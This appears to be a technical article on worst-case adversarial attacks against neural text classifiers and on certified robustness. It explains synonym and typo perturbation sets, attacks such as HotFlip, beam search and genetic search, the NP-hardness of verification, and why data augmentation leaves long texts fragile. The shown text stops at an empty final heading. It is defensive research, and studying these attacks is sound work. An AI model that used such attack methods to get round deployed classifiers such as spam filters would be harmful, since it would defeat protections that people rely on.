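# Worst-case text attacks: the limits of adversarial training and data augmentation, and the case for formal verification in NLP

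## What it means for a text classifier to be robust in the worst case

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is one example; others sort news stories by topic or mark film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they do well on ordinary text. But a change that a human reader would barely notice, such as a synonym or a mistyped letter, can switch the label. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. They first noticed the problem in image recognition, around 2013, and soon found it in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

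Two early remedies add altered texts to the training data. In data augmentation, developers add randomly altered texts, while in adversarial training they add ones found by searching for alterations that mislead the classifier. Formal verification instead aims to prove, for a given text, that no permitted alteration changes the label. The argument for this extra effort is based on the difference between a classifier's performance on typical alterations and on the worst one.

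### From words to a margin

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used vectors of 300 numbers for words and, in their character-level classifiers, vectors of 150 numbers for characters. As Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, similar words tend to have similar vectors. Swapping "delightful" for "enjoyable" therefore usually changes the network's input only slightly, but even a slight change can alter the classification.

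The network passes these vectors through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits for a review are 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive", softmax gives probabilities of about 82 and 18 per cent. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the most probable label is the one with the largest logit.

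The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the largest logit among the other labels. If the review's correct label is negative, the margin here is 1.5. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the problem as finding the smallest margin over all permitted alterations of the input. Let P(x) be the set of permitted versions of a text x, and m(x′) the margin on a version x′. The classifier is robust at x if m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in P(x).

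Worst-case robustness requires a classifier to label every version of a text correctly, not just consistently. A classifier that gave every version the same wrong label would be consistent but not robust.

### What an attacker may change

The perturbation set P(x) contains the input x and every altered version of it that the classifier must label correctly. Somebody has to decide which changes should leave the label the same, because the mathematics doesn't determine what belongs in the set.

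In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each position in the text its own list of allowed synonyms. They took up to eight nearest neighbours of the original word in a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart, and at test time they used a language model to remove swaps that made the sentence much less plausible. Huang and colleagues took synonym pairs from a paraphrase database and kept those that matched in part of speech. For typos, they gave each character one possible replacement, chosen from the characters next to it on an American keyboard.

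Giving all synonyms the same vector would stop synonym swaps from changing a classifier's output, but it would also leave a sentiment classifier hardly able to do its job. Synonyms have synonyms of their own, so words with different meanings are linked through chains and would have to share a vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary fall into a single class this way, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

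Two rules are common for how many changes may happen at once. Under the every-word rule, which Jia and colleagues follow, any or all of the words may change, each to any entry on its own list. Under the budget rule, which Huang and colleagues follow, at most δ words or characters may change. For a five-word text with two alternatives for each word, the every-word rule permits 243 versions and a budget of δ = 1 permits 11, both counting the original. Because the every-word rule permits every version that a budget does when the synonym lists are the same, a proof under the every-word rule also covers every budget. A budget is more natural for typos, since nobody would expect a classifier to read a sentence with every letter mistyped.

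An example from the experiments of Huang and colleagues shows what worst-case robustness requires. The classifier correctly labelled the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." (spacing as in the data) as negative. The sentence comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers then ran HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose which symbols to swap, and it found no typo that changed the prediction. But when they tried every permitted typo, they found that changing "seen" to "sern" turned the prediction positive.

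The classifier labeled the original sentence correctly and withstood the attack, but it was not robust. A text fails if even one of its allowed versions is misclassified, and this short sentence has 2,951 versions at a budget of three typos. Worst-case robustness is therefore a severe standard. It matters when someone chooses the text on purpose, as a spammer does, and can keep trying until something gets through. It does not measure the chance that a careless typist will fool the classifier by accident, which may be very small.

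### Five kinds of accuracy

Published results use several measures that sound alike and answer different questions.

| Measure | Share of test texts that... | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the classifier labels correctly as written | nominal accuracy |
| Attack accuracy | it still labels correctly after a particular search has tried to break them | adversarial accuracy |
| Robust accuracy | it labels correctly in every version in the perturbation set | true robustness |
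| Exhaustive accuracy | pass when researchers run the classifier on every version; this is robust accuracy, measured exactly | oracle accuracy |
| Certified accuracy | come with a proof of robustness | verified accuracy |

These measures stand in a fixed order, and the reason is clearest for a single text. If there is a valid proof that every version of the text gets the right label, then every version does get the right label, so each certified text is a robust one. If every version gets the right label, no search among those versions can turn up a mistake, so each robust text survives every attack. And a text that the classifier gets wrong as written has failed before the attack begins. Counting over the whole test set gives

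certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The order holds only if all the figures are for the same classifier, test texts and perturbation set. An attack that makes changes outside that set can push accuracy below the certified accuracy without contradicting the proof.

These measures can differ widely. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way and tested it on SST with up to three typos. Its clean accuracy was 79.8 per cent, its accuracy under HotFlip was 36.5 per cent, and its exhaustive accuracy was 10.3 per cent. The HotFlip result therefore overstated worst-case accuracy by a factor of more than three.

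Usually a text has too many versions to run them all, so researchers can't calculate robust accuracy exactly and can only bound it. Suppose an attack breaks 25 of 100 test texts, counting any that the classifier got wrong from the start, and a verification method certifies 60. The 25 are not robust, because each has a known version that the classifier mislabels. The 60 are robust, and the other 15 are undecided, so robust accuracy is between 60 and 75 per cent. A better attack might break ten of the undecided texts and lower the upper bound to 65, while a sharper proof method might certify some of them and raise the lower bound. One can't tell from the width of the range alone whether the attack was weak or the proof method crude.

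Jia and colleagues reported such lower and upper bounds on worst-case accuracy for 1,000 IMDB film reviews, using an attack that recombines candidate texts with a genetic algorithm. For a convolutional network (one that slides a small filter along the text) trained with certification in mind, certified accuracy was 74.2 per cent and attack accuracy 75.0, which places worst-case accuracy within one percentage point. For the same kind of network trained with data augmentation, the two figures were 0.3 and 35.2 per cent. Even the upper bound is poor. The lower bound may be near zero because almost no review was safe from attack, or only because the proof method could not handle a network that was not trained for it.

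Under the budget rule, certified accuracy is a curve that varies with δ, the number of changes allowed. Each text has a certified radius, the largest number of changes for which the guarantee holds, and certified accuracy at δ is the share of texts whose radius is at least δ. *CluCERT* (2025) reports this curve for large language models on a version of SST and on AG News, a collection of news stories.

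### Sound methods and complete methods

Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed robust accuracy only if the verification method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a fragile text. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, because a method that certified nothing would also be sound, with a certified accuracy of zero. A method is complete if, whenever it declines to certify a text, a version of that text that breaks the classifier really exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes completeness as the absence of false alarms.

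Running the classifier on every version of a text is a sound and complete way to verify its robustness. Li and colleagues observe that a perfect attack, one that always found a damaging input if one existed, would also amount to complete verification, because its failure would prove that no such input exists. Real attacks can miss damaging inputs, so surviving one doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

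Most practical verification methods are sound but incomplete. They compute ranges that are guaranteed to contain every score the network could produce on the perturbation set, but these ranges may be wider than necessary. Albarghouthi gives a small example with two labels. If the rival's score must lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and the correct label's between 0.3 and 0.4, the correct label always scores higher and the text is certified. If the correct label's range is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the two ranges overlap and the check fails. There may still be no version of the text that gives the rival the higher score, so the text is left undecided, like the 15 in the example above.

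Complete methods avoid this, but for standard networks the problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as networks grow. Text adds another difficulty. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe their work as the first to apply a complete verifier based on logical constraint solving to NLP. Their verifier checks continuous regions of the embedding space, and most points in such a region correspond to no sentence, so it can find a genuine failure that no one could type. Completeness for the region therefore doesn't guarantee completeness for the set of texts the region encloses.

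Some methods also relax soundness. Their guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent, so they can certify a fragile text as robust in the remaining cases.

### From images to text

Verification came to text from computer vision, where the usual perturbation set lets every pixel become slightly lighter or darker. By 2018 researchers were training image classifiers with interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. In September 2019 two groups applied IBP to text: Huang and colleagues, at DeepMind, and Jia and colleagues, at Stanford. The main obstacle was that words are discrete, while pixel values vary almost continuously. Both groups handled this by enclosing the separate word or character vectors in a continuous region. The models they tested were small even by the standards of 2019.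 The DeepMind group used networks with a single convolutional layer. The Stanford group also covered recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, and a model with attention, a mechanism that weighs words against one another.

Both papers' claims to be first need their qualifications. The DeepMind group wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to introduce verification for neural networks in NLP. But Ko, Lyu and colleagues had published certificates for recurrent networks in May 2019, in *POPQORN*, with language among the applications. Those certificates covered small numerical shifts of the input vectors, not the replacement of one word with another. Jia and colleagues claimed the first models provably robust to all the word substitutions in their particular family, but cited provable defences for simpler classifiers, some for spam filtering, from as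 early as 2004.

Definitions of robustness have stayed in use longer than the networks they were first applied to. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) still use the definition from Jia and colleagues, in which every word may be replaced by a near neighbour in an embedding space and the label must stay the same for all combinations of replacements. Casadio and colleagues found, however, that the field had no common methodology, and that researchers offered sophisticated algorithms but often said little about the practical problems of applying them to language.

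## Why the worst-case text is hard to find

An attack can miss the worst version of a text partly because words are discrete and changes to them combine in an enormous number of ways. Researchers usually give these two reasons, but the number of versions can't be the whole explanation, since some problems with more candidates than any computer could list have quick exact solutions.

### Counting the versions

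Suppose L characters of a text may change, each to a single alternative. There are C(L, j) ways to choose j of them, where C(L, j) is the binomial coefficient. With a budget of δ, the number of altered versions is therefore

C(L, 1) + C(L, 2) + ... + C(L, δ).

The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters. It has 26 possible versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for a total of 2,951.

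Huang and colleagues reported the size of the largest perturbation set in each of their test sets, this time counting the original text.

| Test set and type of change | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not reported |

The typo figures equal the formula's result plus one for the original text, with L = 205 for SST and L = 721 for AG News. Exhaustive testing on AG News was not feasible beyond two typos, because the formula gives about 62 million versions of the longest text at three. On SST the researchers had to stop at three typos, since a fourth would have produced about 73 million versions of the longest sentence.

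If only a small, fixed number of edits is allowed, the number of possible versions grows as a power of the text's length. Doubling the length multiplies the number of three-typo versions by about eight. If every word may be replaced, the number grows much faster, because the choices for each word multiply. When word i has kᵢ substitutes, the text has (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)...(kₙ + 1) versions, including the original. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the count as (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each, leaving out the original.

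Jia and colleagues found that the film reviews in their data had a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A review with just 33 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has more than 10³¹ versions. A computer that tested a million versions a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to test every version of the median review.

### Why size alone is not the obstacle

A linear bag-of-words classifier gives each word a fixed number of points, regardless of word order, and its margin is a constant plus the sum of those points. The worst version under the every-word rule therefore uses the option with the fewest points for each word. A review of 100 words with eight substitutes each has about 10⁹⁵ versions, but finding the worst one requires looking up only 900 numbers.

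A budget of δ substitutions adds little computation. For each word, one computes the largest drop in the margin that any of its substitutes can cause, then makes the δ substitutions with the largest drops. If the margin is 1.0 and the three largest drops are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the worst version with two changes still has a margin of 0.1, which proves that the text is robust at that budget.

The method works because each word's effect is the same whatever happens to the other words. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks in general. If every layer only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, verification reduces to linear programming, which has fast algorithms. With the non-linear units that practical networks use, the problem becomes NP-hard.

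Now suppose that three changes A, B and C are available, the budget is two, and their effects depend on one another.

| Changes made | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| A | 1.2 |
| B | 1.1 |
| C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | −0.5 |

Only A and B together break the classifier. Greedy search, which makes the best single change and then looks for the best addition to it, starts with C. From there it can reach only the two combinations that include C, both with a margin of 0.9, so it never tests A with B. Testing A and B separately doesn't reveal the problem either, because each makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. Adding their separate effects gives a predicted margin of 1.3 for the pair.

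A single unit can produce such a trap. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Let a be 1 if change A has happened and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for change B. A unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 0 for either change alone and 1 for both together. If the network subtracts 1.8 times that output from the margin, the margin for the pair falls from the predicted 1.3 to −0.5.

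You can test every combination of three changes, but in a text with hundreds of words, any pair or larger group of changes might have an effect like this, so the number of combinations starts to matter.

### Why gradients help less than with images

An attacker who knows an image classifier's weights can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the error fastest. A small step in that direction produces another image. In text, a small step away from the vector for "seen" almost always lands on a point that belongs to no word, so the attacker has to move to a nearby real word, which may lie in a different direction. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) built an attack that estimates a direction from the classifier's outputs and then jumps to the nearest word. They had to add a rule that rejects the jump when it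 makes the attack worse.

HotFlip avoids the empty space between words by scoring only real substitutions. As Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) explain in *HotFlip*, the method represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one place to another. If J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, the estimated effect of the swap is

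∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. One run of the network forwards and one backwards yield this estimate for every possible swap in the text. Computing the exact effects would take a separate forward run for each swap.

The estimate is a straight-line approximation, reliable only for small steps, and replacing a symbol is often not a small step. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "past" to "pas!t", the nearest words in their character-level network's representation were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task". In the A and B example, the gradient at the original text does not reflect the danger, because the input to the ReLU unit is −1 there and its output stays at zero under any small change.

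In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) attacked a convolutional network on three tasks, allowing changes to a fifth of the words. An attack that chose substitutions from the gradient alone succeeded on 12.8 per cent of news articles, 3.4 per cent of emails and 9.1 per cent of Yelp reviews. Greedy search using the classifier's actual outputs succeeded on 28.4, 24.9 and 45.0 per cent.

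Their own method did better than either, with 45.4, 45.3 and 55.9 per cent. It uses the gradient only to select up to five promising words, then tries combinations of substitutes for them and keeps the best. This would find A with B if both were among the selected words. Part of the advantage over greedy search may come from some randomness deliberately included in the network. Lei and colleagues note that the effect of changing one word is hard to tell from such noise, while the effect of changing five is easier to see.

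### How the search algorithms work

Most attacks on text classifiers combine a rule for proposing changes with a general-purpose search. Greedy search tests each possible one-word change, keeps the best and repeats. For W words with T substitutes each, the number of queries to the classifier grows as W²T. A faster variant first ranks the words by importance, for instance by deleting each one and measuring how much the score changes. It then goes down the list once, giving each word its best substitute, so the number of queries grows only as WT.

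Beam search keeps the best b partial solutions at each step instead of one. In the example above, a beam of width two keeps C and B after the first step, extends B with A and finds the damaging pair. But a fourth change that lowered the margin to 0.9 on its own would push B out of the beam, and the search would fail again. A wider beam can keep B despite more such changes, but the computation grows in proportion to the width.

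HotFlip can use either greedy or beam search to make multiple flips, recomputing the gradient after each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on AG News with a beam width of ten, changing at most 10 per cent of the characters. Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the texts, even counting only errors the classifier made with at least 90 per cent confidence. Greedy search fooled it less often.

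Genetic search maintains a population of altered texts. In the version that Yoo and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks a random word in a text each round and replaces it with the best available substitute. It then builds new texts by taking each word from one of two parent texts, and more successful texts are more likely to be chosen as parents. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced this approach for word substitutions to get around the limits of gradient-based attacks.

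Because the word is chosen at random, A or B can enter the population even though each looks unhelpful on its own. If one parent contains A and the other B, a child that takes each word from either parent with equal probability has a one in four chance of inheriting both. Particle swarm optimisation is similar, but mixes each text with the best version found so far.

When the set of possible texts is large, each of these methods tests only a small fraction of it. Jia and colleagues ran their genetic attack with 60 texts for 40 rounds. With up to eight substitutes per word, the attack tests roughly 19,000 versions of a review, out of a median of 10³¹ possible versions. It can still succeed if damaging versions are common or if the model's scores guide the search towards them. When it fails, some untested version may still be damaging.

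Genetic search also takes longer than greedy search. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), which concerns attacks on methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, reports that it took about 250 per cent more time per example, even with only ten texts and at most ten rounds. Researchers are still developing such algorithms, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents one called GAversary.

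### Hardness results

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm, even one that avoids testing every version of a text, could always find the worst one quickly for every classifier.

Lei and colleagues proved that choosing the best combination of substitutions is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up exactly to a target. For example, the numbers might be 4, 7 and 9 and the target 13. Each number becomes the value of one word, and each word has a single substitute with the value zero, so changing a word removes its number from the total. If the attacker's score is highest when the total is closest to 13, the best attack changes the 7 and leaves 4 + 9. An algorithm that always found the best attack would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. (The formula printed in the proof maximises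 the distance to the target, but the argument needs the smallest distance.) The classifier in this argument is linear apart from a final step that compares the total with the target, so a small departure from linearity is enough to make the problem hard.

The paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a complete verifier therefore needs a search that takes exponential time in the worst case. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several definitions of robustness lead to equally hard problems. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so depth isn't the cause.

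*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold. For each clause, three ReLU units add ⅓ to the output for every condition that holds, and a fourth subtracts any excess over ⅓, so a satisfied clause adds exactly ⅓ and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. The highest possible output therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can hold together, which is NP-hard to compute.

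Soltanalian's network accepts any input between 0 and 1, whereas text allows only discrete word choices. However, he proves that the maximum is always reached at some combination of 0s and 1s. Each input can therefore represent a word with one synonym, with 0 for the original and 1 for the substitute. This makes the worst-case problem for text hard even with one synonym per word and one hidden layer.

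The difficulty doesn't always depend on a network's exact weights. Soltanalian analysed what happens when random noise is added to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for weights between −1 and 1. He proved that, if randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no exact verifier can handle every starting network in polynomial time on average over the noise. Approximate answers can be hard to compute too. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of activation functions, estimating a network's worst-case output to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard even when the network is only six units wide.

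These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Some tasks that count as easy in theory are also impractical. If at most three typos are allowed, testing every version of a text takes polynomial time, but the longest AG News text would require 62 million runs of the network.

### When greedy search is provably good

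Lei and colleagues also looked for classifiers on which a simple search has a performance guarantee. Let f(S) be the highest score an attacker can get for their chosen label by replacing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a word to S never raises f by more than adding it to a subset of S would. If f is submodular, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible gain.

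The A and B example violates the condition. Allowing the attacker to change only A doesn't help, because the attacker does best to leave it alone. But if the attacker can already change B, also allowing changes to A reduces the lowest attainable margin from 1.0 to −0.5.

Even where the condition holds, 63 per cent of the best attack's effect may not be enough to change the label. If the best attack on a submodular classifier lowers a margin of 1.0 by 1.5, greedy search might lower it by only 0.95 and fail. The guarantee would be more useful for proving robustness. If greedy search lowered the same margin by only 0.5, no attack could lower it by more than about 0.79, so none could change the label.

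However, Lei and colleagues prove submodularity only under narrow conditions. For convolutional networks, the windows of text that the filter reads must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and none of the substitutions considered may lower any filter's output. For recurrent networks, the memory passed from word to word must be a single number, and the weights and activation function are also restricted. The proof therefore doesn't cover the recurrent network in their experiments, which had 512 hidden units.

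The convolutional theorem also seems to require that each word have only one substitute. Suppose that five filters each add 1 to the score when any word triggers them. Word 1 has two substitutes, one that triggers filters 1, 2 and 3 and one that triggers filters 4 and 5. Word 2 has a substitute that triggers filter 1, and word 3 has one that triggers filter 2. The highest possible score is 3 if only word 1 can change, still 3 if either word 2 or word 3 can change too, and 4 if all three can change. Word 3 therefore adds nothing when only word 1 can change with it, but adds 1 when word 2 can change as well, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

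### How well simple searches do in practice

Simple search does better in experiments than the theory suggests. Yoo and colleagues noticed that papers proposing a new search algorithm often changed the perturbation set as well, so a higher success rate might only reflect a larger set. They compared the algorithms on identical sets, attacking a recurrent network and BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. Particle swarm optimisation needed on average 6.3 times as many queries (excluding one outlier) as a beam search of width eight, and its success rate was only 1.2 per cent higher. The genetic algorithm was generally worse than that beam search. Yoo and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future work, that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular.

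The averages hide some larger gaps. The results for BERT on two kinds of review show how much the set matters.

| Texts and source of substitutes | Greedy search: success (queries) | Beam of width eight: success (queries) | Particle swarm: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, near neighbours in an embedding space | 20.6% (35) | 21.8% (175) | 21.8% (2,413) |
| Yelp reviews, synonyms from the WordNet database | 63.2% (1,480) | 67.3% (9,674) | 74.9% (28,971) |

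The elaborate searches gain about one percentage point over greedy search on the short reviews, but swarm search gains almost twelve on the longer Yelp reviews.

Berger and colleagues attribute the small gaps to how few substitutes the embedding-based benchmark allows. Under its strict similarity rules, a word in the vocabulary has 0.72 permitted substitutes on average, and further rules remove some of those, so even a crude search can try most of the options. A random search that kept sampling broke 17.3 per cent of the short film reviews, against 20.6 per cent for greedy search, although the random search had the advantage of being able to change a word more than once. When the researchers removed the similarity rules and allowed 50 neighbours per word, damaging versions were so common that greedy search succeeded every time and the random search 98.7 per cent of the time.

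We can learn little from either setting about texts whose damaging versions are rare and depend on particular combinations of changes. Comparing attacks can't settle the matter either. If several searches each break about 20 of 100 texts, the other 80 may be robust, or they may have damaging versions that all the searches miss for the same reason.

Only a proof or an exhaustive test can independently check whether an attack has found the worst-case text, and the comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results. The genetic attack missed almost nothing on the convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained with certification in mind, but HotFlip missed damaging typos in many of the sentences that Huang and colleagues tested exhaustively.

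## What data augmentation covers and what it misses

Data augmentation avoids the search problem. For each training text, the developer draws altered versions at random from the perturbation set, gives them the original's label and trains the model on both the original and the altered versions. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Belinkov and Bisk did this with typos for machine translation, for example by swapping two letters ("cehese" for "cheese") or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("cheeae"). The same alterations work for classifiers.

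Jia and colleagues added four versions of each text, drawn uniformly from its perturbation set. Huang and colleagues drew one version and gave it the same weight in training as the original.

### An average where robustness needs a maximum

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Let ℓ(x′) be the loss on a version x′ and N the number of versions in P(x). With uniform draws, augmentation reduces an estimate of the average loss,

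(1/N) Σ ℓ(x′), summed over all x′ in P(x),

while robustness depends on the largest loss,

max ℓ(x′) over all x′ in P(x).

With two labels, the classifier is right when p is above one half, which means the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. A text is therefore robust exactly when its largest loss is below that threshold.

The average loss can be low even when the maximum is far too high. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 altered versions at a budget of three typos. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95 per cent on all but one of them, and 5 per cent on that one. The loss is about 0.05 on each of the others and 3.0 on the exception, which raises the average by only 0.001. Correcting the exception would lower the average by about as much as raising the probability on the other versions from 95 to 95.1 per cent. Training on the average loss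 therefore does little to favour correcting the exception.

A low enough average loss would prove robustness, since losses are never negative and no single loss can exceed the average times the number of versions. But for this sentence the average would have to be below 0.69/2,951, or about 0.0002, and computing it exactly would mean running the model on every version anyway.

### How much random draws cover

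Suppose that the sentence is in the training data and that exactly one of its 2,951 altered versions flips the label. The chance that k independent draws include that version is

1 − (1 − 1/2,951)^k.

Four draws have about a 0.14 per cent chance of finding it, and 64 draws have about a 2.1 per cent chance. Reaching a 90 per cent chance takes about 6,800 draws, more than twice as many as the tests needed to check every version once, because random draws often repeat versions.

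A single damaging version among 2,951 is a hard case for random sampling, and this sentence may be easier. The damaging version that Huang and colleagues found changes only "seen" to "sern". If that typo flipped the label regardless of any other changes, all 326 versions containing it would be damaging, and 20 random draws would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. Random copies are good at finding common failures, but they can miss a rare one, which is enough for an attacker.

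### Generalising to versions never drawn

Coverage alone can't explain how well augmentation works, however. The sentence about the million times comes from the test set, and augmentation draws no copies of test texts. If an augmented classifier resists attacks on those texts, it must have generalised from the substitutions in its training data.

There is good reason to expect data augmentation to give some protection against combinations of substitutions that the network never saw in training. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, about 25,600 words have substitutes, with at most eight each. The network therefore has at most about 205,000 word pairs to learn, far fewer than the 10³¹ versions of the median film review, and common pairs appear in many training texts. A network that learned to treat "films" and "movies" almost alike would be safer on every combination containing them.

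The results of Jia and colleagues show that models trained with data augmentation generalise, up to a point, to altered texts they were not trained on. On IMDB film reviews, augmentation raised their convolutional network's accuracy under attack from 7.9 to 35.2 per cent. Their recurrent network and a simpler model that averages the word vectors gained about as much. The four altered copies of each review cover practically none of its possible versions, so nearly all of the gain must come from generalisation.

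Increasing the number of augmented copies per review from 1 to 64 never brought the convolutional network's accuracy under attack close to the 75.0 per cent that certified training achieved.

Augmentation did better on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence, which is much shorter than a film review. Augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 40.5 to 68.5 per cent for a model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence, and from 40.3 to 70.8 per cent for a model with attention.

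Augmentation's gains on IMDB and SNLI are nearly the same in percentage points. But the attack hurt the normally trained models much more on IMDB, where it lowered the convolutional network's 89 per cent clean accuracy by about 81 points. Augmentation recovered about a third of that loss, compared with about two thirds on SNLI for the model that adds up word vectors.

All these figures are upper bounds. The lower bounds are of little help, because the proof method certified only 7.7 and 1.4 per cent of the SNLI texts for the two augmented models.

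### Why long texts stay fragile

An example with a linear classifier shows why length matters so much under the every-word rule. In this example, a review has a margin of 3 and 100 replaceable words, each with one substitute. Half of the substitutes lower the margin by 0.1, and the other half raise it by 0.1.

In a random version, each word has an even chance of changing, so the gains and losses mostly cancel. The margin averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one random version in a billion. An attacker who makes only the 50 harmful changes lowers the margin by 5, to −2. To make the classifier robust on this review, training would have to shrink each harmful effect from 0.1 to below 0.06. Training on random versions does little to shrink these effects because the classifier already labels practically all of those versions correctly.

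In a ten-word sentence with the same margin and the same kinds of substitutes, the five harmful changes would lower the margin by only 0.5. The worst possible drop grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the typical variation among random versions grows only with the square root of the length. Small effects that augmentation leaves behind may therefore be harmless in a short sentence but add up to a wrong label in a long review.

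Real networks aren't linear, but the errors that Jia and colleagues examined fit this account. Augmentation did not prevent the errors that the genetic attack could cause only by changing many words. The network had trained on plenty of reviews with most of their words replaced, because a word with eight substitutes changes in eight out of nine random copies on average. But probably hardly any of those reviews had replacements that all pushed towards the wrong label.

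The augmented network's confidence was also little help in predicting which reviews the attack would succeed on. Of the reviews that it labelled correctly before the attack but incorrectly afterwards, 87 per cent had originally been given a probability above 70 per cent for the correct label, compared with 92 per cent for the normally trained network.

### Exact measurements on short texts and small budgets

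Huang and colleagues could measure the effect of augmentation exactly because their budgets were small enough for exhaustive testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with normal training, then with augmentation.

| Texts and budget | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, three typos | 79.8 → 79.8 | 36.5 → 37.8 | 10.3 → 13.7 |
| SST, three synonyms | 84.8 → 85.4 | 71.3 → 72.7 | 69.8 → 71.6 |
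| AG News, two typos | 89.5 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 | 65.1 → 72.0 |

With typos on SST, augmentation recovered only about 5 per cent of the accuracy lost in the worst case. This is consistent with the coverage calculation, since these perturbation sets are the largest in the table, with up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence. The synonym sets are far smaller, and there was less lost accuracy to recover.

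The number of possible versions doesn't explain everything, though. An AG News story has up to about 50 times as many versions as an SST sentence under synonym substitution, yet augmentation recovered 28 per cent of the loss on AG News and only 12 per cent on SST with synonyms. This may be because the budget limits the number of changes, so a longer text gives the attacker more places to make changes but doesn't allow more of them. Two typos leave most of a news story intact, while three changes to a short sentence can damage most of the words that carry its opinion. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

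Data augmentation also left BERT vulnerable to attack, although BERT has more knowledge of language than these small networks. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tested it on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They allowed one typo in every word, including inserted and deleted letters, which gives even "the movie was miserable" more than 430 million versions. Adding four copies of each training text with random typos raised average accuracy under attack from 6.6 to 12.2 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2 to 83.1 per cent.

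On one task, detecting whether two sentences are paraphrases, attack accuracy fell from 10.0 to 1.0 per cent, a drop the average does not show. The attack was a limited beam search, with a width of five and only a few typos tried for each word, so true robust accuracy is probably even lower.

### Where augmentation is enough

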